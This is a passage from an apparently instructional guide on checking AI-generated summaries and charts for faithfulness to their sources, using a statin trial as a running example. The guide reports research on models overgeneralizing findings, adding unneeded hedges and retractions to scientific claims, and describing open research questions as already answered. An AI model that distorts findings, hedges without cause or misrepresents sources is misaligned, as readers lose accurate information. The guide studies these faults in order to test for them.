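The best-known figures come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published as a follow-up to a BBC study. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue, and a fifth had major accuracy problems.

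Both figures include problems other than wrong numbers. The journalists also assessed sourcing, context and whether an answer separated opinion from fact, and a third of the answers had serious sourcing problems. An answer could therefore count among the "almost half" even if every number in it was right. The figure of a fifth is closer to a rate of wrong numbers, but it includes outdated information and invented details of any kind. The assistants were also answering questions about the news, with no single source record to present, so the errors include failing to find the right article as well as misreporting it. The results are good evidence about asking an assistant for news in 2025, but they tell us little about how a current model would summarize a table it was given.

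#### Hallucination leaderboards

The software company Vectara publishes a regularly updated ranking of models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Each model summarizes the same private set of articles, and a detector called HHEM scores each summary for consistency with its article. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

The rates depend heavily on the articles. On an earlier set of short documents, the best models had rates of 0.6 to 0.9% in August 2025, according to a copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of scientific software. The current set is harder, with over 7,700 articles of up to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* gives May 2026 rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Because the articles changed, these higher rates don't show that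 models got worse.

The small GPT-5.4 Mini had a rate of 5.5%, lower than any of these larger models. It may still not be the safest choice for numbers, because the detector scores each summary as a whole and doesn't separate wrong figures from wrong names. Models that write longer summaries also have more chances to fail. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's researchers, introduces a second leaderboard with a different judge to make the comparison more reliable. The leaderboard is useful for narrowing down a list of models, but the tester still has to run the chosen ones on the records they will be used for.

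### Where the errors fall

Errors in long summaries tend to be more common near the end. Yang and colleagues asked several models for summaries up to 30% as long as the source, divided each summary into fifths and scored each fifth. The last fifth was the least faithful to the source for most of the models. The researchers confirmed this by hand for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For sources of about 8,000 tokens, 93% of the facts in the first fifth of its summaries were true to the source, compared with 65% in the last fifth.

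The decline in faithfulness toward the end of a summary may be partly because writers put the main points first and leave the obscure ones for last. This doesn't fully explain it, because human-written news summaries were least faithful around the middle and recovered afterwards. Yang and colleagues also found that Llama's attention to its own earlier text increased as the summary grew, which makes an early mistake more likely to affect later sentences. Qwen2.5's attention was spread more evenly, and its summaries showed no decline at the end. This is a correlation in two models, so the cause remains uncertain.

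The position of a fact in the source can also affect how faithfully a model summarizes it. Wan and colleagues found that models from the time of GPT-4o often summarized the beginning and end of a long input more faithfully than the middle. To measure this, they matched each summary sentence with the document that best supported it, so that documents left out of the summary would not look misreported.

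Newer models seem to have less trouble with information in the middle of their input, at least when they answer questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to each question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst positions, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model they tested. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. But in *MGAL* (2026), a long-document test published in August, accuracy on tasks about single words and whole paragraphs was still lowest when the answer was in the middle.

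Evidence about summaries is thinner. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that the order of the articles made almost no difference to summaries of several news stories, but the measure was ROUGE, which counts shared words and would barely change if a digit were wrong. Source length still matters for recent models. On popular-science articles, Liu and colleagues found that the human lead over them in faithfulness grew from 0.26 points on a five-point scale for shorter sources to 0.57 for longer ones. Yang and colleagues tested older and mostly small models, so we don't know whether the latest ones still make more errors towards the end of their summaries.

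A tester can easily check whether a particular model's accuracy depends on where a number appears in a long record by making three copies of the record, with the key quantity near the beginning of one, the middle of another and the end of the third. If the model gets the quantity wrong more often in one position, the tester should put important tables elsewhere. When checking only a sample of claims from a long report, the tester should draw some from every part, because the opening pages may be more accurate than the rest.

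### Numbers that come with their arithmetic

Most of the work in checking a summary goes into finding where each number came from. Some systems avoid this by keeping a record of the source and the calculation. Datta and colleagues make it a formal requirement in EpiNarrate: for every number x in a report on a dataset D, there must be a computation π that a program can run, such that

π(D) = x

For the absolute risk reduction in the pravastatin trial, π would be "take the placebo risk and subtract the pravastatin risk".

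EpiNarrate separates the arithmetic from the writing. It sorts the scenarios by their features, such as who gets a booster and how well the virus escapes immunity. Rules then determine which comparisons are allowed. Under one rule, two scenarios must differ in exactly one feature, so the system can't attribute an effect to boosters when it came partly from a milder virus. The system calculates the differences, picks the most informative ones and gives them to a language model to put into words.

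In tests on three rounds of COVID-19 projections, a model verifier confirmed 100%, 89% and 100% of EpiNarrate's numbers. GPT-5.5, working directly from a sample of the data, did about as well, with 100%, 88% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 60% and 75% in the last two rounds. EpiNarrate had a clearer advantage in coverage, making more numerical claims than GPT-5.5 and including more of the findings from experts' own reports. GPT-5.5 left out some headline results, such as a projected double peak.

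The comparison also shows why an accuracy rate should come with the number of claims it is based on. In one round, an older model called T5-Large scored 100% because it stated only one number and got it right.

DataSTORM attaches a database query to each number, so the researcher auditing it could check separately whether the query answered the question and whether the sentence matched the result. No query was substantively wrong, although three of the 50 were uncertain. The five errors arose when the model put the results into words. Without the queries, someone could have mistaken these errors for bad data or bad analysis and tried to fix the wrong part of the system.

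Readers who can see the queries can also spot when two correct numbers are not comparable, which a claim-by-claim check can miss. Liu and colleagues found that, without a special check, DataSTORM could define "political violence" by one database column in one query and by another column in the next. When it counted events involving Fano, an Ethiopian militia, one query looked for the group only among the main participants, while another also searched associated groups and written notes. A report that compared two such counts could show a rise in violence that came entirely from the change of definition. The check raised the consistency score, as judged by GPT-5 on ten topics, from 0.41 to 0.55 out of 1, so many inconsistencies remained.

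Testers can get the same kind of evidence from an ordinary model by requiring it to list the row, filter and formula behind every number. They should run the calculations themselves, in a spreadsheet or a short program, because a model can write down a correct formula and a wrong result. They also need to compare the filters wherever a summary puts two numbers together. For the pravastatin summary, asking for the formula would have let testers catch the 24, since 1 ÷ 0.024 is about 42, and the model would have had no row to cite for the ten-year claim. Testers would still have needed the reference entry to find the missing placebo risk.

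## Checking scope, certainty and framing in a summary

A summary can get every number right and still change the finding. Suppose a model writes these two summaries of the pravastatin trial for patients:

> **Summary A:** Pravastatin lowers the risk of a first coronary event by 31%. Adults with high cholesterol should consider taking it.

> **Summary B:** Among men aged 45 to 64 with high cholesterol, 5.5% of those given pravastatin had a first coronary event within five years, compared with 7.9% on placebo.

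A program that searches the record for the numbers in both summaries would find them all. But summary A goes well beyond the trial. It refers to "adults", which includes women and people over 64, whom the trial didn't study. It uses "lowers", which suggests that the drug works for anyone, for as long as they take it, whereas "lowered" would describe what happened to these men over five years. It turns the result into advice, although the decision to take a drug also depends on side effects and the patient's own risk. It also gives the 31% without a baseline risk or any sign of how uncertain the figure is.

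### A field-by-field test

To find changes like these, the tester reads the summary without the record, writes down what a reader would learn about each field of the reference entry, and compares these notes with the entry. The entry needs two more fields. "Form of the claim" records whether the source reports a result for its participants or makes a general statement. "Advice" records any recommendation and the group it applies to. For the pravastatin result, these fields are "result for the participants" and "none".

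| Field | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Value and rounding | Correct | Correct |
| Unit | Relative reduction only, with no baseline | Percentage of men in each group |
| Population | "Adults": too broad | Correct; "first" implies no earlier heart attack |
| Period | Missing, so the effect sounds permanent | Five years |
| Comparator | Missing, but readers will assume no drug | Placebo |
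| Denominator | Not needed, as there are no group percentages | Each group separately |
| Uncertainty | Missing | Missing |
| Form of the claim | General statement in the present tense | Past result for the participants |
| Advice | Added | None |

Both summaries leave out the confidence interval. Under the half-truth test, whether that is a distortion depends on the reader. A patient would probably draw the same conclusion after reading "17 to 43%", because the drug helped at either end of the range. A health service working out the cost of preventing one coronary event might draw a different one, because the number of men it must treat could be 30 or 75. Summary B is therefore good enough for patients but not for the health service.

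Summary A fails because of two sentences. The first is labeled "altered" because it applies the 31% to people outside the trial, and the second is labeled "unsupported".

### How often models broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarized 100 full medical articles. Four of the models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024, and the researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025.

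Two coders marked a text as "generalized" if its conclusions contained at least one of three things:

- **A generic:** a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or percentage, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **A finding in the present tense:** "lowers" where the researchers could have written "lowered".
- **A recommendation:** a statement about what doctors, patients or governments should do.

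They marked all other texts as "restricted". Summary A meets all three conditions and summary B meets none. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed. (Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.79 and 0.95.)

One of the abstracts reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified two weekly doses, a 26-week period and the patients' other treatments, and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary contains no wrong numbers, but it omits the doses, the period and the comparison with placebo.

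Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions. The table shows how many summaries had them, first when the researchers only asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
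| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Models differ widely, and newer versions often did worse. LLaMA went from 51 to 89 and Claude from 19 to 40. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers train models on human ratings, and that raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to precise ones. They didn't test this explanation. They recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That recommendation seems too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened 22 of the medical abstracts and narrowed only 2.

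Results for the general science journals are less informative because 88 of those 100 abstracts already had generalized conclusions, which a model could hardly make broader by this measure.

#### Asking for accuracy, and temperature

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model that received the request except Claude. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of such a conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the request backfired in the way that trying not to think of a pink elephant does for people. A simpler possibility is that the models took "inaccuracies" to mean factual errors, and so did not check scope more carefully. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no clear difference.

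Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always picks the most probable word, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot in a browser can't change this setting.

#### The comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize research for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

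This does not mean that generalized conclusions were five times as common, because odds grow much faster than percentages when a feature is common. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. For LLaMA 3.3 on the medical abstracts, the share of generalized conclusions rose from 20% to 89%, about four and a half times, while the odds rose from 20/80 to 89/11, about 32 times. The published odds ratio, which adjusts for other factors, is 39. A tester should report the two percentages, just as a summary of a drug trial should give both risks.

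The human writers were also a strong comparison group. Press officers and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate, and Peters and Chin-Yee expect they would do worse.

### When a broader statement is acceptable

Peters and Chin-Yee argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the scope of that text, because the researchers may have held back from a broader claim for lack of evidence. They accept much of the case for broader summaries, pointing out that science depends on generalizing from samples, that generics make difficult material easier to follow, and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means now. A patient who wants to know what a drug does, for example, doesn't get a direct answer from a sentence about what happened to 6,595 Scottish men in the 1990s.

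The reply is convincing when a summary drops the population or adds advice, but less so when it changes the tense. In one of their examples of overgeneralization, a trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5's summary said it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would act differently because of that change. The coding scheme also counts "the study suggests that pravastatin lowers risk" as generalized, despite the hedge. Their percentages therefore measure how often models broadened a conclusion, and the share of summaries that would mislead someone is probably lower.

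The effect of wording depends partly on the reader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each conclusion had three versions: a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), one in the past tense, and one hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on a five-point scale how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use or share it. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

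On average across everyone, the past tense made a conclusion seem 0.36 points narrower and very slightly more credible. Hedging made it seem 0.30 points narrower and a little less credible. Biomedical researchers and psychologists rated the generics as narrower than laypeople did, by 0.48 and 0.32 points respectively. The models rated them as broader than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53.

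A scientist can therefore write "statins reduce the risk" and mean something narrower than a patient will understand. Switching to the past tense helps, but it helps experts more. It lowered psychologists' ratings of scope by about half a point more than it lowered laypeople's. For patients, naming the group and period studied is safer than relying on "lowered" to imply them.

The participants also chose the best way to report a significant result with a medium effect. Among the humans, 64% chose "this study suggests that" and only 6% chose the bare generic, which many of them called overconfident. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, often giving clarity for non-experts as the reason. DeepSeek's choices were closer to the humans'. These preferences fit the earlier finding that models turn qualified results into generics, but don't show why. One participant thought the past tense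 had a drawback too, because "was an effective treatment" could suggest that the treatment no longer works.

For most tests, a reasonable rule is to accept the present tense if the summary names the population and the period, and to reject a broader population or new advice unless the user wanted the model to go beyond the text. For example, "Pravastatin lowers the five-year risk from 7.9% to 5.5% in middle-aged men with high cholesterol" would pass. A tester who wants to compare results with Peters and Chin-Yee's has to apply their stricter coding too, and should report the rates under both rules.

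### Newer models can err in either direction

All ten models in the 2025 study are now out of date. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of newer models, but it measures certainty instead of scope. The researchers asked models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, to rewrite the scientific ones as news and to simplify the medical ones for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. In one example, a radiologist wrote that lung disease might explain a feature of an X-ray, but the paraphrase by Qwen3, a small open model, said that the disease was the cause.

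Rewriting sentences as news changed their certainty most often. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 56% of the sentences, raising it in 32% and lowering it in 24%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46%, lowering it about twice as often as raising it. On 500 whole abstracts, where the tasks included summarizing, the five main models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had not checked that version of the judge against people's judgments. Even for single sentences, human annotators often disagreed about which version was more certain.

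Repeated paraphrasing can make overstated certainty more common. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. A tester should therefore compare a summary of a summary with the original source, since the change at each step may look harmless on its own.

Belem and colleagues found more distortion at a temperature of 0, while Peters and Chin-Yee found less. The two studies measured different things on mostly different models, so they may both be right, but neither supports a general rule to set the temperature to 0. Instructions helped a little. Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty reduced changes in the news task from 64% to 42%. The instruction to preserve certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, so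 a tester who measured only the average would wrongly conclude that the models had preserved it.

Some recent models can also make a finding sound weaker than it is. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%, for example by writing that the results did not establish what the researchers had concluded. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. The effect disappeared when the prompt asked only for polishing. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, Astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as it did for peer review.

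Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students took a sample of changes made in response to a prompt about reviewers' likely concerns and checked them against the full papers. Of the 48 claims that both agreed Astra had changed, they both judged 28 changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. But most of the extra qualifications they checked, from Astra and two other models, added nothing new for a careful reader. Liao and colleagues studied revision, so their figures don't give an error rate for summaries. They do suggest that a request for accuracy can make some newer models express too much doubt, whereas it led most of the 2025 models to make broader claims. A tester should include such a request as a separate condition.

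### Correct judgments and misleading answers

A model can interpret its sources correctly and still give a misleading account of them. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested this with a question researchers often ask: has anyone already studied this topic?

Zyskind asked six frontier systems from OpenAI and Anthropic 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling. The papers appeared after the systems were trained, and Zyskind excluded them from the systems' searches, so each question should have looked open. Each system answered every question twice. The first time, it searched the literature and replied in its own words. The second time, in a fresh session with the papers from the first search, it had to answer yes or no and give a probability.

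GPT-6 Astra classified 98% of the questions as unstudied when it had to choose, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. For every other system, the gap between these two rates was 30 to 62 percentage points. The ordinary answers rarely said outright that someone had already done the work. More often, they acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier papers as having done most of the work.

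One question was whether a model can use a few of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol replied "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open" and cited a paper on simulating privacy decisions. That paper tested other settings and used much more of each person's history. In a separate judgment, the model answered no and put the chance that an earlier study existed at 30%.

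In their ordinary answers, the six systems claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one important respect. An independent check found 34 of these claims wrong. When the systems checked the papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34. The independent checker was Astra, one of the six systems, and it could have favoured its own answers, but the other five still rejected 25 of their 28 wrong claims.

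These errors stretch a cited paper's finding to cover something the paper didn't test, just as writing "adults" does when a study covered only middle-aged men. They aren't salesmanship, since they make the new project look less original.

#### Rebuilding the answer from separate checks

Zyskind's correction uses the judgments that the models had already made:

1. The model decides, in a separate session, whether anyone has studied the question.
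2. It checks each cited paper separately and notes which parts of the question the paper leaves unanswered.
3. A fixed template puts the decision first, then what the closest paper leaves open, then the other papers as related work. The model doesn't write a new answer.

With the template, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8% to 95%. In a version of the test that gave all six systems the same papers, their combined share rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the systems to begin with their judgment raised that share only to 63%, because the descriptions that followed still made the question sound partly answered.

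All 40 questions were open, so a template that always printed "not studied" would have scored 100%. A second test is more convincing because half of its 60 questions had already been studied. In that test, the template raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly gave the correct status from 47% to 88%. The template also repeats any mistake the model makes in judging whether a question has been studied. With the same papers, Claude Fable 5.1 reached only 82%, because it had wrongly judged the other questions to be studied.

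The sample has only 40 questions, most of them about machine learning, and AI models did all the grading. The 8% could plausibly be anything from 0 to 18%, but a gap of 90 points is too large to be due to chance. The method is also easy to adapt. For the pravastatin trial, a tester could ask the model separate questions about who took part, for how long, compared with what, and whether the record contains any recommendations. If the answers are right and the summary is wrong, the model extracted the facts correctly and the errors arose in the writing. A template such as "Among [population], [risk] on [drug] and [risk] on [comparator] had [outcome] within [period]" would then fix most of them.

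### Spin in the source record

The source record may itself be slanted, in which case a faithful summary repeats the slant. An example from medicine is spin, which means presenting a trial's results more favourably than the evidence supports, such as by stressing a secondary outcome when the primary one showed no benefit.

Spin is common in abstracts, which are often the only part of a paper that a model or a busy doctor reads. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding of spin in about 60% of abstracts from trials whose primary result was not statistically significant. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (2025), Perlis used GPT-4 Turbo to screen 663 abstracts of trials and meta-analyses from three leading psychiatry journals. The model flagged possible or probable spin in 44.6% of them.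 In a validation test, it had caught every abstract with spin but wrongly flagged 9% of those without it. If its error rates were the same in psychiatry, the true share would be about 39%.

Spin often involves no false numbers. One of the abstracts in the study by Yun and colleagues described a breast cancer trial with a hazard ratio of 0.92 (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The hazard ratio here is the rate at which the disease progressed on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one. The published abstract called the new treatment "at least as effective" as the old one. A neutral version, written by researchers for an earlier experiment, gave the same ratio but said that the new treatment was not more effective. The interval includes 1, so the trial had not shown a difference, and the rate of progression could have been up to 14% higher on the new treatment.

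Yun and colleagues gave 30 such pairs to 22 models, most of them now old, and asked how beneficial each treatment seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. The spun version raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 0.7 for human experts in the earlier experiment. The models then wrote plain-language summaries of both versions. Three models rated the summaries, and those based on spun abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the rater. No patients read the summaries, so the effect on real readers may differ. Asking a model to look for spin before it rated an abstract takes little effort, and it reduced the average difference from 3.4 points to 1.1.

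Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, offer a way to find sources whose conclusions may mislead. They showed a model only the conclusion of a cancer trial's abstract and asked whether the trial had met its primary goal, then asked again with the whole abstract. Among 104 trials that had failed, GPT-o1 classified 10 as successes when given only the conclusion, but not when given the full abstract. Six of those 10 conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome, and one reported a benefit only in a subgroup. The method also gives false alarms. In two cases the conclusion clearly stated which treatment had done better, but the model failed to identify that treatment as the control.

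An abstract can be slanted even when no trial has failed. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a model to score how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, the statement was weakest in the discussion, where researchers usually explain the limits of their work. The scores come from a single model, but they suggest that a summary made from the abstract alone will often sound more certain than the full paper.

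The tester should therefore write the reference entry from the results and the primary outcome rather than copy the abstract's conclusion. If the model saw only a spun abstract and repeated it accurately, the tester should record an inherited error and leave it out of the distortion rate, because the spin came from the researchers. The summary still isn't fit to publish, and the remedy is to give the model the full paper.

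## Checking charts drawn by code

Suppose a model writes this program to chart the result of the pravastatin trial:

```
groups = ["Placebo", "Pravastatin"]
risk = [7.9, 5.5]
plt.bar(groups, risk)
plt.ylim(5, 8)
```

The values in the second line are right, but the last line starts the vertical axis at 5%. This makes the placebo bar almost six times as tall as the pravastatin bar, although the risk with placebo is less than one and a half times the risk with pravastatin. If the second line had 6.5 instead of 5.5 and the axis started at zero, the chart would draw its values in proportion, but one of them would be wrong. The tester has to check the values and the drawing separately, because a chart can pass one check and fail the other.

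### Comparing the plotted values with the record

The best way to check the chart is to compare the table that the program passes to the plotting library with the reference entry. The tester can have the program save this table just before it draws the chart. The file that the program loaded is a poor substitute, because the program may have since filtered, averaged or regrouped the data. Besides the values, the tester should check the units, the number of rows, and which groups and periods remain.

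Grouping errors are easy to miss. In *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to chart data from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistics office. One request was for the regional distribution of newborn boys and girls in the Caribbean Netherlands. Claude 3.5 plotted a single average for the whole territory. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 grouped the births by year, and Llama also drew the boys' and girls' bars on top of each other, which hid some of the boys' bars. Of the four charts in the paper, only the one by OpenAI's o1 compared the regions. The other three may well have shown correct totals or averages, but they didn't answer the request.

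### Recovering the values from an image

Sometimes the tester has only a picture of the chart. If it has no printed values, the tester can measure the bars with a tool such as WebPlotDigitizer. The user marks two known points on the axis and clicks on the top of each bar, and the tool converts the height in pixels into a value:

value = a + (b − a) × (h − hₐ) ÷ (h_b − hₐ)

Here a and b are the two known axis values, hₐ and h_b are their heights in the image, and h is the height of the top of the bar. If the 5% mark is at height 0, the 8% mark is at 300 pixels and the top of the pravastatin bar is at 50 pixels, the value is 5 + 3 × 50 ÷ 300, or 5.5%.

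The precision depends on the range of the axis. On this chart, one pixel is a hundredth of a percentage point. If the same 300 pixels covered 0 to 100%, the difference between the two groups would be about 7 pixels, and a one-pixel error would change it by 14%. The tester should work out what one pixel is worth before deciding how large a mismatch to accept.

He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, interviewed five people who regularly extract data from charts. All five relied mainly on interactive tools of this kind, which they trusted but found slow. With stacked bars, clicking an upper segment gives the height of the stack up to that point, so the user has to subtract the segments below. Four of the five had also tried giving the image to an AI model and asking for a table. One of them said the model often repeated a value in several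 consecutive cells. In their own tests, He and colleagues found that models usually got the rows and columns right but had trouble with exact values when the chart had no labels.

*Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (Berkane, Wang and Majumder, 2026) shows how much models differ. On a standard set of charts, many with printed values, GPT-5.1 scored 85 out of 100, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 88. On a new set of 1,000 charts without printed values, GPT-5.1 fell to 51 and Claude to 61, while Gemini stayed at 88. The new charts also had about seven times as many data points, so the lack of printed values explains only part of the drop. The score combines the accuracy of labels and values, so it is not the percentage of values that were right.

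Berkane and colleagues improved the results of several weaker models by asking for the same table up to 20 times and taking the median of each cell. The largest gain was from 35 to 43. The spread of the answers can also help identify readings that need checking. If five readings of the pravastatin bar are 5.4, 5.5, 5.5, 5.6 and 6.9, the median is 5.5 and the median distance from it is 0.1, or about 2%. A much larger spread would be a reason to measure the bar by hand. A small spread is weaker evidence that the reading is right, because a model may misread the axis in the same way every time.

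Most tests don't require the whole table. Measuring by hand the two or three bars that make up the key quantity takes a few minutes and is safer than asking a model to do it.

### When the model has to find the data

In the cases so far, the model was given a record to work from. "Deep research" systems instead search the web for information and write long reports, often with charts. Many of them plan what a chart will show before finding out which figures are available, then look for evidence, draw the chart and check it.

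For *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a typical plan-then-check system of this kind and examined 20 randomly chosen reports from it. Before the check, the evidence collected for the charts supported 11.1% of the plotted values. The check could correct a value if the evidence contained the right one, but it couldn't search again or change the plan. After the check, 80.8% of the values still had no support.

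The researchers then tried a filter that kept a chart only if every value in it had a complete trail back to the evidence. The filter removed all the unsupported values, but it also cut the average number of charts per report from 6 to 1.45. A model's rating of how well the reports combined charts and text fell from 2.82 to 1.73 out of 5.

A stricter check can't help when the plan needs data that the system hasn't found. For example, a plan might call for statin use in ten countries since 2000 when the available sources cover six countries since 2010. Yue and colleagues' own system, FECA, keeps the purpose of the chart but can change its measure, categories and period to fit the evidence. In this example, it could chart only the six countries. After each search, a model compares the evidence with the plan and accepts or revises the plan. If no version fits after four rounds, the system drops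 the chart. FECA accepted only 24.5% of its plans in the first round and another 54.1% after revising them.

Revising the plan improved accuracy, but searching longer without revising it did not. With a single search and no revision, 77.7% of the plotted values were correct. Repeated searches for the same plan produced more charts but lowered the share of correct values to 70.3%. Adding revision to the repeated searches raised it to 86.1%.

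#### The two audits

Yue and colleagues compared FECA with six other systems on 100 research topics. In the first audit, GPT-5.4 read each number from the chart and compared it with the source the system had supplied. The value, measure, unit, subject and period all had to match. If that source didn't settle the question, a second audit searched the web for evidence about the same quantity.

The table gives results for FECA, two commercial systems (from OpenAI and Perplexity) and two research systems that write reports with charts (TVIR and MMDR). "Wrong" combines the errors from both audits.

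| System | Correct in the supplied source | Correct elsewhere on the web | Wrong | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FECA | 82.67% | 3.41% | 1.58% | 12.34% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 60.73% | 2.43% | 15.38% | 21.46% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 55.99% | 2.58% | 10.19% | 31.24% |
| TVIR | 32.01% | 5.38% | 17.84% | 44.77% |
| MMDR | 8.48% | 1.25% | 13.46% | 76.81% |

A value is wrong if the evidence gives a different figure for the same quantity. It is "not found" if neither audit found evidence about that quantity, so it could be true, out of date or invented. In a written summary, the matching labels would be "altered" and "unsupported". Neither kind of value is faithful to its source.

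The audits found evidence to check less than a quarter of MMDR's values, so its 8.48% does not mean that more than 90% of them were false. Of the values with evidence, 58% were wrong, compared with 20% for OpenAI's system and 2% for FECA.

The audits counted a value as correct if it was within 10% of the source, a margin wide enough to distort a comparison like the one in the pravastatin trial. Three graduate students also compared pairs of reports on 20 topics without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred FECA's numbers to MMDR's on 90% of the topics. They preferred FECA's numbers to OpenAI's on only 35%, with 40% tied, which is a much smaller lead over OpenAI than the audits suggest.

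These percentages don't apply to a model that charts a spreadsheet it has been given, because it doesn't have to find the data. The spreadsheet may still have missing values, though, and the same remedy applies. The user can ask the model to change the chart or leave out a category when a value is missing, and to report that it has done so.

### The lie factor

Once the values are right, the tester can check whether the drawing exaggerates the difference between them. Tufte's lie factor measures this by dividing the size of the effect in the drawing by its size in the data. The size of an effect is the change from one value to another, divided by the value chosen as the base.

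On the axis that starts at 5%, the placebo bar is 2.9 units tall (7.9 − 5) and the pravastatin bar is 0.5 units tall (5.5 − 5). The lie factor depends on which of them is the base:

| Base | Effect in the drawing | Effect in the data | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo (control group) | 2.4 ÷ 2.9 = 83% | 2.4 ÷ 7.9 = 30% | 2.7 |
| Pravastatin (treated group) | 2.4 ÷ 0.5 = 480% | 2.4 ÷ 5.5 = 44% | 11.0 |

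Both answers are correct. With placebo as the base, the drawing makes a 30% reduction look like 83%. With pravastatin as the base, it makes the placebo risk look 480% higher instead of 44%. In a chart over time, the earlier value is the natural base, but the two groups in a trial have no such order. A lie factor is therefore ambiguous unless its base is stated, and someone who wants to make a chart look worse can choose the smaller value as the base.

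A little algebra shows where the two answers come from. Cutting off the bottom of the axis leaves the difference between the bars at 2.4 units and shortens only the base. If the base value is b and the axis starts at a, then

lie factor = b ÷ (b − a)

This gives 7.9 ÷ 2.9 = 2.7 and 5.5 ÷ 0.5 = 11.0. The other bar's value doesn't appear in the formula, so the lie factor would be the same even if the drug had made almost no difference. In the earlier example of patient satisfaction rising from 50% to 52% on an axis that starts at 49%, the lie factor is 50.

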